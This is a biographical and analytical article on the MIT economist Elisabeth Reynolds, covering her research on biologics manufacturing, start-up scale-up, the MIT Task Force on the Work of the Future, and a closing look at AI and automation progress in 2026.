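# Elisabeth Reynolds: from the MIT Industrial Performance Center to the White House

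## Early career and a doctoral thesis on where biotech drugs are made

Elisabeth Reynolds is an American scholar of manufacturing and regional economies. From 2010 to 2021 she directed the Industrial Performance Center (IPC), an MIT research unit that studies innovation, productivity and competitiveness, largely through fieldwork in companies. From 2018 she also co-led the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future, an institute-wide study of how technologies such as AI and robotics change jobs. From 2021 to October 2022 she worked in the White House at the National Economic Council (NEC), which coordinates the president's economic policy across departments. She is now Professor of the Practice at MIT and the editor of *Priority Technologies*, which MIT Press published in April 2026.

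Most of her work concerns advanced manufacturing, meaning production that relies on new technology, specialized skills and continuing process innovation. It includes semiconductors and biotech drugs but generally not T-shirts. It appeals to governments partly because it can provide middle-tier jobs, which have middling pay and usually don't require a four-year degree. Her work also uses the idea of an industry cluster, a geographic concentration of companies in one field with their suppliers and local institutions such as universities. The economist Alfred Marshall gave the classic explanation of clusters in 1890. He argued that nearby firms can hire from the same pool of trained workers, use the same specialized suppliers and learn from each other.

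### The route to MIT

Reynolds earned a degree in government from Harvard in 1989 and a master's in economics from the University of Montreal in 1997. Before her doctorate, she directed the City Advisory Practice at the Initiative for a Competitive Inner City, according to her MIT staff biography, *Elisabeth Reynolds*. Michael Porter founded the non-profit, which works on job and business growth in inner-city and urban areas. He is a Harvard Business School professor whose writing did much to bring the idea of clusters into economic policy.

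In her doctoral thesis, *Institutions, Public Policy and the Product Life Cycle*, Reynolds (2010) calls Porter "largely responsible" for her decision to pursue a PhD combining industrial organization, geography and economic development. She writes that her years at the Initiative introduced her to the questions that determined her career. The Initiative worked on how poor neighborhoods could attract and grow businesses, and her thesis examines the related question of how a rich, expensive state can keep factories.

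Porter sat on her thesis committee, though by her account he was the member least involved in the research. Frank Levy, an urban economist at MIT, chaired it. Richard Lester, who headed MIT's nuclear science and engineering department, also supported her work at the IPC. Charles Cooney, a chemical engineer, gave her the technical grounding. She recalls that when she first approached him, she had no idea what a biologic was.

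### The argument about factories in rich places

In her thesis, Reynolds disputes a view common in American business and politics in the 2000s, that manufacturing has little future in high-wage regions, so places like Silicon Valley and Boston should design products and "let others produce what Americans think up." Even people in the biotech industry held this view. In spring 2009 the head of the Massachusetts Biotech Council said that the state should encourage innovation among its biotech companies and stop trying to lure biotech manufacturers.

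Reynolds thought this a false choice. She argued that in some industries innovation draws factories to expensive places, and she used the manufacture of biologics as her example. A biologic is a drug that living cells produce. Researchers hand over a promising line of cells, and a process development team works out how to grow them, first in five-liter vessels and eventually in tanks of up to 25,000 liters. The team must also work out how to purify the protein that the cells secrete. Cells that thrive in a small vessel may not thrive in a large one. Much of what the team learns is tacit, meaning that nobody has managed to write it down. "It sits in people's heads," one executive told her. So the people who make the drug want to be near the people who discovered it.

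To explain what happens next, she turned to product life cycle theory, which the economist Raymond Vernon set out in 1966. A company in a rich country invents a product to meet a new want. It first makes the product at home because the design is still changing and it needs to be close to its buyers and suppliers. With no competitors yet, it can tolerate high costs. As the product matures, the production process becomes standard, and the company invests in fixed equipment, produces large volumes and becomes more concerned about costs. Demand grows in other rich countries, and the company considers building plants there. In the last stage, production moves to low-wage countries, and the country that invented the product imports it.

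By 2009 many scholars considered Vernon's theory obsolete, because companies were innovating in many countries at once and moving production abroad before it was standardized. Vernon had conceded in 1979 that globalization was making the theory less useful, although he expected it to keep working for smaller innovating firms and thought a modified version would fit industries with few sellers. Reynolds argued that biologics is one such industry, with two amendments to the theory.

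Her first amendment is that regulation and patents slow the cycle down. A patent lasts 20 years, and she estimates that a company can expect about 12 years of sales without competition after development and trials. During that time it has less reason to look for the cheapest site. It also avoids countries that protect patents poorly. Regulation slows the cycle further because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the plant and the process as well as the drug, so a company that changes its plant or process risks delay.

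The second amendment concerns what "low cost" means. In Vernon's account, companies move production to find cheap labor, but manufacturing labor equals only about 3 to 9 percent of a biologic's sales, so lower wages save little. Reynolds found companies moving production instead to what she called tax-advantaged locations, chiefly Ireland, Singapore, Switzerland and Puerto Rico. When she wrote, the US federal corporate tax rate was 35 percent. Ireland taxed drug manufacturers at 13 percent or less and Puerto Rico at 4 percent or less, while Singapore and Switzerland could offer a zero rate for 20 years. None was a low-wage location in Vernon's sense. She described them as a "middle station" between the United States and places like India and China.

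She illustrates the tax incentive to manufacture in Ireland with an example of $100 in drug sales. The sales leave $75 in gross profit, and she attributes 15 percent of that, or $11.25, to manufacturing. The company owes $3.94 in tax on that $11.25 at the American rate, but about $1.40 at the Irish rate of 12.5 percent. The saving of $2.54 per $100 adds up to tens of millions of dollars a year for a drug with a few billion dollars in annual sales.

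### What she counted and whom she asked

Reynolds combined interviews with data on factory capacity. According to her methods chapter, she conducted 47 interviews with 28 senior executives at 20 companies, and also consulted three industry experts and two lawyers. The abstract's figure of 47 executives is a slight overstatement, because she interviewed several people more than once. She then presented her findings to three focus groups of industry leaders, who could dispute them and argue with each other.

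The figures came from BioProcess Technology Consultants, a Massachusetts firm that tracks public announcements of new capacity. They cover investments from 2002 to 2013 by 96 companies, 63 of them contract manufacturers that make drugs for other firms. The later years are projections. These have some basis, since a commercial plant takes four years or more to build and companies announce their plans early, but companies don't always follow through. Novartis had already put a large Singapore plant on hold by the time she finished her thesis, in which she wrote that firms rarely mothball a plant. But *The Changing Geography of Biomanufacturing* (Reynolds, 2011), a working paper she wrote at the IPC a year later, reports that in 2009 companies had cut, or said they would cut, close to half a million liters of capacity.

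Reynolds combined the capacity figures with the distance between each company's factories and its research centers. Of 42 plants making drugs for clinical trials, 80 percent were within 100 miles of company research, compared with 51 percent of 44 commercial plants. Most of those nearby commercial plants were the company's first. Only 11 commercial plants were more than 1,500 miles away. Companies had acquired three of them by buying another firm or its facilities; tax advantages, often together with rising demand, explained nearly all the rest.

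A company's sales also influenced where it manufactured. Of the 14 companies with more than $1 billion in sales of these drugs, eight had expanded in a place with some form of tax advantage. (When she recounted in 2011, she found seven.) Of the six that had not, four had only one approved drug and one commercial plant. Companies with sales under $500 million mostly stayed near home or paid a contract manufacturer.

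This is decent evidence that companies make biotech drugs near research, but weaker evidence of why. Reynolds counted a plant as close to research if the company did any research nearby, rather than tracing each drug from its laboratory to its factory, which may overstate the proximity. Laboratories and factories could also end up near each other because both draw on a cluster's trained workers, without needing each other. Reynolds says the figures cannot prove the direction of causation.

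The interviews help here because executives could tell Reynolds why they had chosen a site. Several said that having the teams together was useful but not essential, a more modest claim than one might expect from people defending their own plants. But most of the interviews took place in Massachusetts, each interviewee suggested the next, and many of them knew each other. Reynolds could therefore learn how this group reasoned, but not how common that reasoning is across the world or how much weight tax carries against talent in the average decision.

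### One drug's journey

Humira, an arthritis drug from the American company Abbott, is an example of the cycle. Abbott made the drug in Worcester, Massachusetts, through the third and largest phase of clinical trials. Companies usually make the batches for that phase in the plant where they intend to begin commercial production, so that the FDA can approve the drug, the process and the site together. The FDA approved Humira in 2002, and Abbott launched it from Worcester.

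That same year Abbott began building a second plant in Puerto Rico. The plant opened in 2006, and the company moved Humira production there. By the time of the thesis, the drug was earning $3 billion a year.

Executives told Reynolds that a company seldom moves production just to save tax. When demand outgrows its capacity, a company has to spend a great deal on a new plant anyway, and only then considers where to put it. "It's opportunistic," one executive said. This is probably the most useful finding from the interviews, and a table of plant locations would not have shown it. It suggests that a tax break has most of its effect when a successful company is about to build.

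The speed is harder to reconcile with Vernon's theory. Companies kept making three of the first four biologics of this type, all from the 1980s, in the United States or mainland Europe for about 20 years. Humira production moved elsewhere after four years, and Abbott had broken ground in Puerto Rico before it had any long record of commercial production. Reynolds interprets this as the same cycle running faster, as manufacturing methods improved and skills spread. That seems right for Humira, which started near home. It fits Pfizer and Eli Lilly less well, because they were putting their first commercial biologics plants in Ireland and so skipping the home stage. At one point in the thesis she suggests that the two companies may foreshadow what other large drug firms will do, but in the conclusion she says that they do not amount to a trend. If more companies had followed them, the theory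 would still have explained early production but much less of what comes after.

### Whether the laboratory follows the factory

Reynolds found little evidence in biologics for the opposite argument, also popular at the time, that a country that loses its factories will go on to lose its research. Defenders of American manufacturing had given this warning since the 1980s, reasoning that much innovation comes from making things. In her reading, research attracted factories, but not the other way around. Puerto Rico had the factories and almost no biotech research. Ireland and Singapore were spending heavily to build up their own research, but drug multinationals had not moved their laboratories there to be near the plants.

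She did not claim that this holds everywhere. Drawing on other scholars' studies of five industries, she concluded that manufacturing had pulled research toward Asia in personal computers and flat-panel displays, but not in software, semiconductors or conventional drugs. She argued that a region's losses are more local when a commercial biologics plant leaves: skilled jobs, and experienced people who would have trained the next generation and staffed whatever industry came next.

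Reynolds puts the number of jobs in New England at a modest 12,000 or so. Even that is too high, because the official statistics cannot separate biologics from other drug manufacturing and so include ordinary pills, vaccines and herbal medicines. Only ten of roughly 90 drug-manufacturing establishments in Massachusetts made the kind of biologic she studied. But the jobs were good. Average pay across the industry nationally was about $96,000. Around 40 percent of the workers had no four-year degree, and many of them earned $40,000 to $60,000 in the kind of middle-tier jobs that the United States was losing elsewhere.

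Her advice to Massachusetts followed from all this. The state could not change the federal tax rate, so it had little hope of holding on to every blockbuster's second plant. It should go after early production and companies' first commercial plants, and expand the plants it already had. She put worker training and stronger industry institutions at the top of the list and state tax incentives and other public policy at the bottom. (In 2026 she would take up the case for American biomanufacturing again, on a national scale.)

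It is unclear how far Reynolds's argument applies beyond biologics. One thriving industry is enough to refute the view she attacked, that production beyond the prototype cannot survive in a high-wage country. But it doesn't show that makers of batteries or machine tools would behave as drug companies do, and the features that kept biologics at home are unusual. Few products combine a long patent, a regulator that inspects the factory and a risk that a bad batch will kill someone. Reynolds wrote in 2011 that the industry has "few comparables." In the thesis she goes further and suggests that America's ability to compete in advanced manufacturing may depend on an industry having some such peculiarity, which is much less encouraging for manufacturers in general than her case for biotech.

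## Directing the Industrial Performance Center and studying how start-ups scale up

MIT appointed Reynolds executive director of the IPC in 2010, the year she finished her doctorate. According to MIT News, her job was to develop the center's strategy and programs with a faculty council. Richard Lester, who had supported her thesis work, chaired the council with the economist Michael Piore. Reynolds had studied when production of biotech drugs leaves the region where they began, and the post let her study the same question in other industries.

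### A center that grew out of a book

The IPC grew out of *Made in America*, a 1989 bestseller in which a commission of MIT scientists, engineers and economists tried to explain why American productivity was growing so slowly. The commission considered industrial weakness the biggest threat to the country's standard of living, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Basic Changes to Restore Competitiveness Urged* (1989), and thought companies, unions, schools and workers would have to fix much of it themselves. It also recommended a permanent center to continue its work. MIT established the center in 1991 with a grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and put Lester, one of the book's three main authors, in charge.

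The commission had done its research by visiting companies, and the IPC kept the method. Faculty and students would do their research inside American and foreign factories, laboratories and offices, according to MIT News' *Industrial Performance Center Opens*. IPC teams mix engineers with social scientists, so an engineer can judge how hard a process would be to move while a political scientist can ask who paid for it and what they wanted in return. Like the interviews for Reynolds's thesis, the visits are better at showing how a company reached a decision than how common the decision is, and managers tend to make their past choices sound sensible.

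### Production in the Innovation Economy

MIT began Production in the Innovation Economy (PIE), a study of how manufacturing and innovation depend on each other, the year Reynolds was appointed. The United States had lost millions of manufacturing jobs in a decade, while Apple was making enormous profits with almost no factories of its own in the country. The researchers wanted to know what kinds of production a country needs, and where it needs them, to keep innovating and benefit from the results.

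Suzanne Berger, an MIT political scientist, led the study with the biologist Phillip Sharp. Berger had contributed to *Made in America* and helped establish the IPC. Her 2005 book *How We Compete* drew on a five-year IPC project, according to Xconomy's *MIT Launching Follow Up to Landmark Made in America Study*. Reynolds was one of the commission's 21 members, along with Lester, Piore and Charles Cooney, the chemical engineer who had helped her understand biologics.

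Berger described the fieldwork to a Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Suzanne Berger* (2013). The teams conducted 264 interviews, 178 of them in the United States and most of the others in China and Germany. They asked managers to name two or three new ideas the company had tried to bring to market in the past five years. For each idea, they traced where the company found money, engineers, suppliers and know-how, how it chose a place to build, and what failed.

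The commission's main conclusions in 2013 concerned small and medium-sized manufacturers, those with fewer than about 500 employees. To find healthy ones, the researchers began with a list of 3,596 manufacturers that had doubled their revenue and added workers between 2004 and 2008. They interviewed 53 of these and 43 similar firms. They found much innovation, most of which would never appear in patent counts because it consisted of adapting a technology from one use to another. One Midwestern maker of steel components, for example, was trying a lighter construction steel in defense work.

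But these firms had to do almost everything with their own money and people. Few local banks still understood manufacturing, and connections with community colleges and trade associations were weak or missing. Berger called the firms "home alone." Their German counterparts could turn to nearby research consortia, technical schools and applied research centers.

Berger traced the difference to the 1980s, when financial markets began pressing large American corporations to shed factories and laboratories. Their retreat left what she called "holes in the industrial ecosystem," because these corporations had trained workers who later joined smaller firms and had paid for research that others could use. They could also fund their own inventions all the way to market, as DuPont did with nylon.

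Her account fits the interviews, and another PIE group found evidence against a popular rival explanation, a shortage of skilled workers. In its survey of nearly 900 factories, just under 20 percent had long-term vacancies amounting to 5 percent or more of their core production jobs. I am more cautious about her remark that even the strong firms "were not growing fast." The researchers had chosen firms that doubled their revenue just before a deep recession, and the recession probably caused some of the later slowness.

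The commission wanted companies, universities and governments to share resources that no single firm would pay for. In Ohio, the bearings manufacturer Timken moved its coatings laboratory, including its equipment and several researchers, to the University of Akron, where other companies could join a research consortium. Berger told the senators that such experiments were too new for anyone to know whether they would work.

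### What happened to 150 MIT start-ups

For her part of PIE, Reynolds studied start-ups with two of the project's other researchers, Hiram Samel from MIT's business school and Joyce Lawrence from its political science department. They published the results as *Learning by Building*, a chapter in one of the project's books. Reynolds and Samel also wrote a shorter account for engineers, *Invented in America, Scaled Up Overseas*, which ASME published in November 2013.

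The sample came from MIT's Technology Licensing Office, which licenses the university's patents. Between 1997 and 2008, 189 new companies grew out of those patents. The researchers excluded companies that made only software, which left 150 that had to produce something physical. They recorded each company's industry, its funding and whether it was still in business in June 2012.

| Industry | Start-ups | Received venture capital | Still operating | Closed | Merged |
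|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biotech and other drugs | 58 | 59% | 55% | 26% | 19% |
| Medical devices | 31 | 52% | 65% | 3% | 32% |
| Semiconductors and electronics | 26 | 85% | 62% | 19% | 19% |
| Advanced materials and energy | 15 | 33% | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| Robotics | 5 | 0% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Other | 15 | 33% | 47% | 27% | 27% |
| All | 150 | 55% | 59% | 20% | 21% |

These companies had money at the start. Eighty-two of them raised $4.7 billion in venture capital, which is money invested in young firms in return for a share of ownership. (Reynolds and Samel give an average of $74 million per firm, but $4.7 billion divided among 82 firms is about $57 million.) Almost 40 percent of the firms were still raising funds after seven years. The trouble came later, when a company had a working product and needed to make it in quantity.

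### How production ends up abroad

According to Reynolds and Samel, a start-up first builds its prototypes and pilot line close to home, near skilled engineers and suppliers, because speed and quality matter more to it than cost at this stage. It learns from each attempt and tries again.

Then it has to scale up, or move from prototype to commercial production. Reynolds and Samel call this period an "inflection band" rather than an inflection point because it can last for years. According to MIT News, Reynolds told a PIE conference that biotech start-ups often spent two or three years scaling up and could need $30 million to $60 million. That is far more than most software companies need. Venture investors generally want their money back within about seven years, and many would rather sell the company at this point than pay for a factory that might not work.

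At this stage the company lacks complementary assets, which are the production skill, capital and partners that an inventor needs to turn an invention into a business. A large established firm may have all of these, but it may also be a competitor with good reason to take the technology. Most of the companies the researchers interviewed found their scale-up money through corporate investors, which Reynolds and Samel define to include foreign governments as well as multinationals. Such investors can wait longer for a return than a venture fund. Some also offer land, training or facilities, and they often want the work done in their own country.

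So the company builds there, and its engineers finish developing the process in the new plant. Much of what they learn is tacit, like the cell-growing skill in Reynolds's thesis, and tends to stay with the people who did the work. Reynolds and Samel argue that this used to keep young technologies at home. But by 2013, better communications and growing expertise abroad had made it easier to leave the research in Boston and move production before the process was finished.

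One advanced materials company in the study went through most of this. Its chief executive said venture investors could not profit from a $100 million project that needed a decade or more to complete. They were more comfortable with a $20 million software deal, and they pulled away just as his company was preparing for commercial production. He eventually raised $40 million from a government investment fund in an emerging economy, after promising to put some research and manufacturing there. Reynolds and Samel don't report what the company later built, so the case is better evidence of the funding gap than of know-how staying abroad.

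One alternative to going abroad was to raise money on the stock market, but only nine of the 150 companies managed this, and eight of them were biomedical. One of the nine, a surgical device company that had spent $125 million in venture capital, fought off investors who wanted to sell it.

### A loss or ordinary specialization

Perhaps none of this is a problem. Americans are good at inventing things and starting companies, other countries have become good at scaling them up, and both sides can gain from the trade. The materials company might well have closed without its $40 million, and then the United States would have lost the research too.

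Reynolds and Samel accept that each company did what was best for itself and its investors, but they argue that the separate decisions add up to a national loss. The country misses out on jobs, investment and what people learn by building. As an industry's center moves abroad, the best engineers and newest technologies follow. The argument depends heavily on the learning that comes from production. If making this generation of a product teaches people how to invent the next one, a country that gives up production will eventually invent less, and no single company has a reason to consider that loss.

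The evidence for that last step is thin. Berger told the senators about an MIT solar researcher, Tonio Buonassisi, who developed his equipment with toolmakers a few hours' drive away and would have been in trouble if they had closed. The example makes the danger believable, but the harm it describes is hypothetical. Nobody on the project measured whether companies or regions became less inventive after production left, and in 2013 it was probably too early to try.

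Reynolds's own thesis also offers contrary evidence, since she had found little sign that research follows the factories in biologics. I think the two positions are compatible because the timing differs. Abbott worked out in Massachusetts how to make Humira before taking the process to Puerto Rico, whereas the start-ups were leaving with the process half-developed and had more to learn. But about 60 percent of the 150 companies made drugs or medical devices. Biotech was the industry she had found most closely tied to its home region, and biomedical companies were also the ones that could go public. The account of companies pulled abroad seems to fit materials, energy and electronics better, but the sample includes only 41 companies in those fields.

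Reynolds and Samel also don't say in their article how many companies moved production abroad. MIT News' *MIT report identifies keys to new American innovation* mentions discussions with 150 start-ups, but the researchers can't have interviewed all of them. Of the 178 American companies that PIE interviewed, 96 were small and medium-sized manufacturers and about 30 were multinationals, so only about 50 could have been start-ups. The explanation of why companies went abroad therefore comes from a minority of the sample.

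The companies studied also all have ties to MIT. Reynolds and Samel call their results preliminary and say that the companies do not represent American manufacturing start-ups. Berger treated this as a strength, arguing that if companies with MIT's laboratories and Boston's investors behind them struggle to scale up, ordinary ones must struggle more. That argument is reasonable about money but less convincing about moving abroad. A foreign government looking for new technology is more likely to court an MIT spin-off than an unknown firm in Ohio, so MIT companies may be unusually likely to leave.

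Reynolds and Samel suggested possible remedies: more later-stage financing, institutions that build scale-up skills, government purchasing that creates demand, and encouragement for companies to go public. Reynolds was still making this case a decade later, when she called for a "scale-up nation."

### Massachusetts and Brazil

In 2015 Reynolds, Lester and the electrical engineer Charles Sodini published *Growing Innovative Companies to Scale*, an IPC study of whether Massachusetts was losing its promising companies before they grew large. The state and a group of its biggest businesses paid for it. The researchers compared greater Boston with San Francisco, Silicon Valley and New York City from 1990 to 2014, adjusting for population, and defined reaching scale as having $500 million in annual revenue.

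Boston did better than feared. It roughly matched the California regions in advanced manufacturing and in software and Internet services, and beat them in life sciences. But it fell well behind in producing companies on the scale of Google. In software and Internet services, it had also trailed the California regions since about 2000, by roughly 2.5 to 1, both in new venture-backed companies and in companies going public. The researchers found no evidence that investors were selling Massachusetts start-ups earlier than those in California or New York.

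This is a useful check on the idea that impatient investors were holding the state back, but a weak test of "Learning by Building." Start-ups in all three states depend on the same kind of venture capital, so they could be selling too early in all three. A Boston company can also earn $500 million a year while making everything in Asia.

Reynolds also worked with Yilmaz Uygun to study how new knowledge reaches Massachusetts manufacturers, especially the smaller ones. In *Strengthening advanced manufacturing innovation ecosystems*, Reynolds and Uygun (2018) concluded that the state had plenty of assets but poor connections between them. State-supported organizations mostly helped one firm with one problem at a time. PIE had made much the same complaint about the whole country. According to SSTI's *MIT Calls for Stronger Links Between MA Manufacturers, Innovation Ecosystem*, a 2015 IPC report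 had already urged the state to adopt a manufacturing strategy, preferably built on regional consortia of companies and public bodies.

Reynolds worked on manufacturing for three Massachusetts governors, according to Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy's *Professor Elisabeth Reynolds*. She also sat on the executive committee of the Advanced Manufacturing Collaborative, through which the state develops and carries out its manufacturing plan.

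Her main project abroad before 2018 was in Brazil, where SENAI, the national industrial training service, was setting up a network of innovation institutes. Reynolds, Lester, Piore and the political scientist Ben Ross Schneider studied the conditions under which innovation does and doesn't happen in Brazil, including the political obstacles to any long-term strategy. The team published seven working papers in June 2017, according to MIT's *Industrial Performance Center*, the annual report Reynolds signed that year.

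By then the IPC was also studying how new production technology changes people's jobs. Reynolds and William Bonvillian, the former head of MIT's Washington office, wrote a paper on production systems, the future of work and education. MIT's Academic Council discussed the paper's subject that same June as a possible new area of research. MIT launched the Task Force the following February.

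## The MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future

By 2017 a widely cited study had projected that robots or AI could soon do nearly half of all jobs in industrialized countries. That November MIT's president, L. Rafael Reif, wrote that automation would transform work and that people could still decide whether the result was inclusive. He called on those who led and benefited from the technology to help lead the response.

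Martin Schmidt, the provost, announced the Task Force in February 2018. In his letter to the university, *MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future* (Schmidt, 2018), he asked the Task Force's members how new technologies are changing work and the skills people need, how innovation can be made to complement human abilities, and how civic institutions can ensure that the gains contribute to equal opportunity and shared prosperity. In posing two of these questions, MIT assumed before the research began that people can steer technology.

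### Who did what

David Autor and David Mindell chaired the Task Force, and Reynolds was its executive director. Eighteen other MIT professors and more than 20 graduate students joined them, according to MIT News' *Report outlines route toward better jobs, wider prosperity*. The Task Force also had a board of 22 advisers from business, government and universities, and a board of 14 scholars who advised on the research.

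Autor is a labor economist, and much of the evidence on jobs and pay in the final report comes from his own research. Mindell is an engineer and historian who has written several books about how people work with machines. He studied driverless vehicles for the Task Force with the roboticist John Leonard and the graduate student Erik Stayton. Reynolds brought the IPC's practice of visiting companies and its long interest in how firms take up new technology. At the launch she told MIT News that regions and countries were responding to the new technologies in quite different ways, and that the research should try to learn from this.

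Reynolds signed the final report with the task force's two other leaders, so its general arguments are not hers alone. Her documented research includes a study of large factories, written with three colleagues, and a study of an insurance company, which she led. *The Work of the Future* (Autor, Mindell and Reynolds, 2020) describes the insurance study in some detail.

The insurer had begun with robotic process automation, software that carries out tasks by following fixed rules. The results disappointed its managers because employees with the same job did the work in different ways, and the software could not handle the variation. One leader said consulting firms "did a huge disservice to firms like ours" by promising savings of billions.

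An AI system for checking legal bills did better. The company spends more than a billion dollars a year on outside lawyers and employs a couple of dozen auditors to go through the bills. Data scientists, programmers and auditors spent months building a model that eventually reached 85 percent accuracy. The auditors had resisted the idea but accepted it when the model picked up anomalies they had missed. Soon the model was saving millions of dollars a year, and the auditors moved on to more complex work.

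Reynolds's team found that when the insurer automated, it slowed hiring in the affected departments rather than laying off entire teams. This is easier on current employees but leaves fewer openings for people who would have applied later.

### The argument of the final report

Autor and colleagues published their report on November 17, 2020. They argue first that technology creates work as well as replaces it. Automation makes people more productive at the tasks that remain, as when a roofer gets a nail gun. It raises incomes, and people spend the money on things that other people make. It also produces new occupations, such as wind turbine technician. More than 60 percent of the jobs Americans did in 2018 did not exist in 1940.

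Autor and colleagues also point out that the share of adults in paid work rose through most of the 20th century, which would be strange if machines were making people redundant. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the overall rise reflects women entering paid work and does not isolate the effect of automation. In the figures they use, the share of women in paid work rose from 18 percent in 1890 to 57 percent in 2015, while the share of men fell from 84 to 69 percent. Autor and colleagues concede that no economic law requires new work to replace all the old work.

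In its interim report, the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future (2019) forecast that industrialized countries would have more job openings than people to fill them over the next two decades, because their labor forces were growing slowly, their populations were aging and immigration rules were tightening. The forecast implied that governments should worry more about the quality of jobs than the number.

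The second part of the argument is that change comes gradually. Major technologies often take about 40 years to go from invention to full adoption, the authors write, and their colleagues kept finding less automation than they had expected. Suzanne Berger, who had led PIE, took a team to 44 manufacturers, 34 of them small or medium-sized. One Ohio firm had more than a hundred robots, and its workforce had more than doubled. Over five years, the other small and medium-sized firms in Ohio had bought a total of one robot, those in Massachusetts one, and those in Arizona three. Managers said they made many products in small batches, and switching a robot between tasks cost too much. Programming and installation make up about three-quarters of the expense of a robot.

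Frank Levy, who had chaired Reynolds's thesis committee, and Arshia Mehta, a student at Wellesley College, found much the same in warehouses. Software for tracking goods was widespread, but in one industry survey only 15 percent of respondents used autonomous mobile robots. Autor and colleagues expected driverless vehicles to be in "limited use by 2030," even in trucking, which they considered one of the easier cases.

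American output per hour rose by 108 percent between 1948 and 1978, and the pay of production and nonsupervisory workers rose by 95 percent. From 1978 to 2016, output per hour rose by another 66 percent, but their pay rose by only 10 percent. Autor and colleagues blame this gap on weak labor institutions, the laws, organizations and customs that help workers share in productivity gains, rather than on machines destroying work. Unions had shrunk, Congress had let inflation erode the minimum wage, and the government had opened trade with Mexico and China without doing enough to help the workers who lost their jobs.

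The main evidence for this explanation is that other rich countries had the same technologies and did better by their workers. According to MIT News, low-skill jobs in the United States pay 79 percent of what they pay in Canada and 57 percent of what they pay in Germany. That is strong evidence that low pay is partly a choice. Whether institutions account for the whole gap between productivity and pay is less clear. Autor and colleagues cite OECD figures for 24 countries from 1995 to 2013, in which American productivity grew 1.3 percentage points a year faster than the median wage. The difference was only 0.2 points in Germany, but in Korea, which the interim report had listed among the countries that shared their gains far more equally, it was larger than in the United States. Autor and colleagues accept that technology is probably part of the explanation, since pay fell behind productivity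 in other countries too. Institutions seem to explain the size of the American gap better than its existence.

### The proposals and the book

The recommendations for the next presidential administration covered skills, job quality and innovation. Autor and colleagues wanted more federal money for programs that prepare people without four-year degrees for middle-class jobs, with rigorous evaluation of the results. A good model was Project QUEST in San Antonio, which finds out what workers local employers will need and then trains low-wage workers for those jobs. In a randomized trial, its graduates were earning over $5,000 a year more than the control group by the ninth year. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that much less is known about retraining middle-aged people who have lost their jobs.

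To improve job quality, the task force proposed a federal minimum wage of at least 40 percent of the national median wage, rising with inflation. It also proposed opening unemployment insurance to more part-time and low-paid workers and making it easier for workers to bargain collectively, including in occupations the law excludes, such as domestic and farm work.

On innovation, they called for more federal research spending and wanted it to favor technology that makes workers more capable (augmentation) over technology that does their tasks (automation). They also wanted to help small manufacturers buy new technology, and to change a tax code that in their view rewards companies for buying machines instead of investing in people. These last two aims conflict somewhat. MIT News reports that the tax changes included ending accelerated depreciation, which lets a company deduct the cost of equipment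 sooner. Ending it would make new machines more expensive for small firms, which Berger's team had found were buying very few of them.

The three leaders turned the report into a book with the same title and a foreword by the Nobel laureate Robert Solow. MIT Press published the hardcover on January 25, 2022 and the paperback on October 3, 2023, which is why the dates given for the book differ. Leigh Bureau's *The Work of the Future* lists both editions.

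### Inside twelve large manufacturers

Berger's team had concentrated on smaller firms, which can seldom afford the newest equipment. Reynolds studied large ones with Susan Helper, an economist at Case Western Reserve University, and two MIT researchers, Daniel Traficonte and Anuraag Singh. The final report names Helper as the team's leader. Large manufacturers usually adopt new production technology first, so if they were not changing radically, the industry as a whole was probably not about to either.

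*Factories of the Future* (Helper, Reynolds and colleagues, 2021) reports on 12 companies in Massachusetts, Michigan, Ohio and Pennsylvania, each with well over 1,000 workers. Several were in the car industry. Over two years, the researchers interviewed mostly senior managers, such as operations directors and chief technology officers, and until March 2020 they usually also toured the plants. They asked what technology the company had acquired in the past five years and why, how workers' tasks had changed, and what new skills the company needed.

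They found no single new way of organizing production. Mass production, and later the "lean" methods that spread from Japan in the 1980s, had each offered a model that others could copy. The companies were now buying sensors, connected machines and data software, but mostly adding them to their existing factories. Some wanted flexible plants with highly skilled workers, while the head of manufacturing research at one maker of industrial parts hoped to have "a labor-less factory" within five years.

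A large tire manufacturer was trying the flexible approach. It normally made tires in batches of tens of thousands, but carmakers had begun asking for up to 20 different products for a single vehicle, and foreign competitors were already moving into the market. So the company built a pilot plant in Ohio to make batches of about 75. It gave all of the plant's roughly 15 workers the title "innovation tech." Three or four were just out of engineering school, and the rest were longtime employees with less formal training. "You can get machines that talk better than ever," one member of the team said, but the plant really needed people who could interpret them.

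The team took nearly a year to produce a tire ready for customers. Before the pandemic, the company planned to use its methods in a new European plant, because Europe buys more customized tires. Meanwhile, it was closing mass-production plants in the United States and moving the work to Mexico, where pay was much lower. This closely resembles the product cycle in Reynolds's thesis, in which skilled people at home work out a new process while standardized production moves somewhere cheaper. It also shows that a question about automation can reveal little about a factory's future, since the American workers at the closing plants were losing their jobs because of relocation rather than robots.

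Most managers said they were buying automation to improve precision, safety and product quality rather than to replace workers. Helper and colleagues expected slower hiring rather than mass layoffs, as Reynolds's team had found at the insurer. The managers' stated motives are hard to judge, since few would want to tell a visiting researcher that they hoped to cut jobs. A Boston plant manager told Berger's team that automation was as much about quality as about headcount, but the number of workers at that plant had fallen by half in two decades.

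Helper and colleagues acknowledge that in most cases they did not talk to shop-floor workers, and that 12 companies are too few for general conclusions. They offer the cases as illustrations, but still conclude that significant job loss from automation is "not imminent or visible on the horizon," which is a broad claim to base on so few companies. They mention another problem in an endnote. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo found that French firms that adopted robots tended to add workers while employment across their industries tended to fall. A researcher who visits only the adopters will therefore miss the jobs lost at their competitors.

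The study explains more convincingly why new technology so often disappoints. At one car-parts maker, data scientists wrote a program to predict when cooling fans would need maintenance, without consulting the technicians who had maintained them for up to 30 years. The technicians didn't trust the program, although it turned out to be right. Helper and colleagues thought incentives were often to blame for such episodes, while managers tended to blame a dislike of change. Workers might have to learn a new system on top of their usual duties, for no extra pay, and worry that it would replace them. Companies did better when they involved workers early.

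### The forecast in late 2026

Software has moved much faster than the Task Force expected. Autor and colleagues wrote that experts agreed human-like artificial general intelligence was "far in the future." In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of a minimal version before 2028 at over 50 percent, according to Digg. AI did narrow tasks in 2020, but AI agents now carry out long projects. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Jarred Sumner, describes moving about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. Driverless cars are closer to the forecast that they would start in limited areas. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, but California had just barred its cars from freeways.

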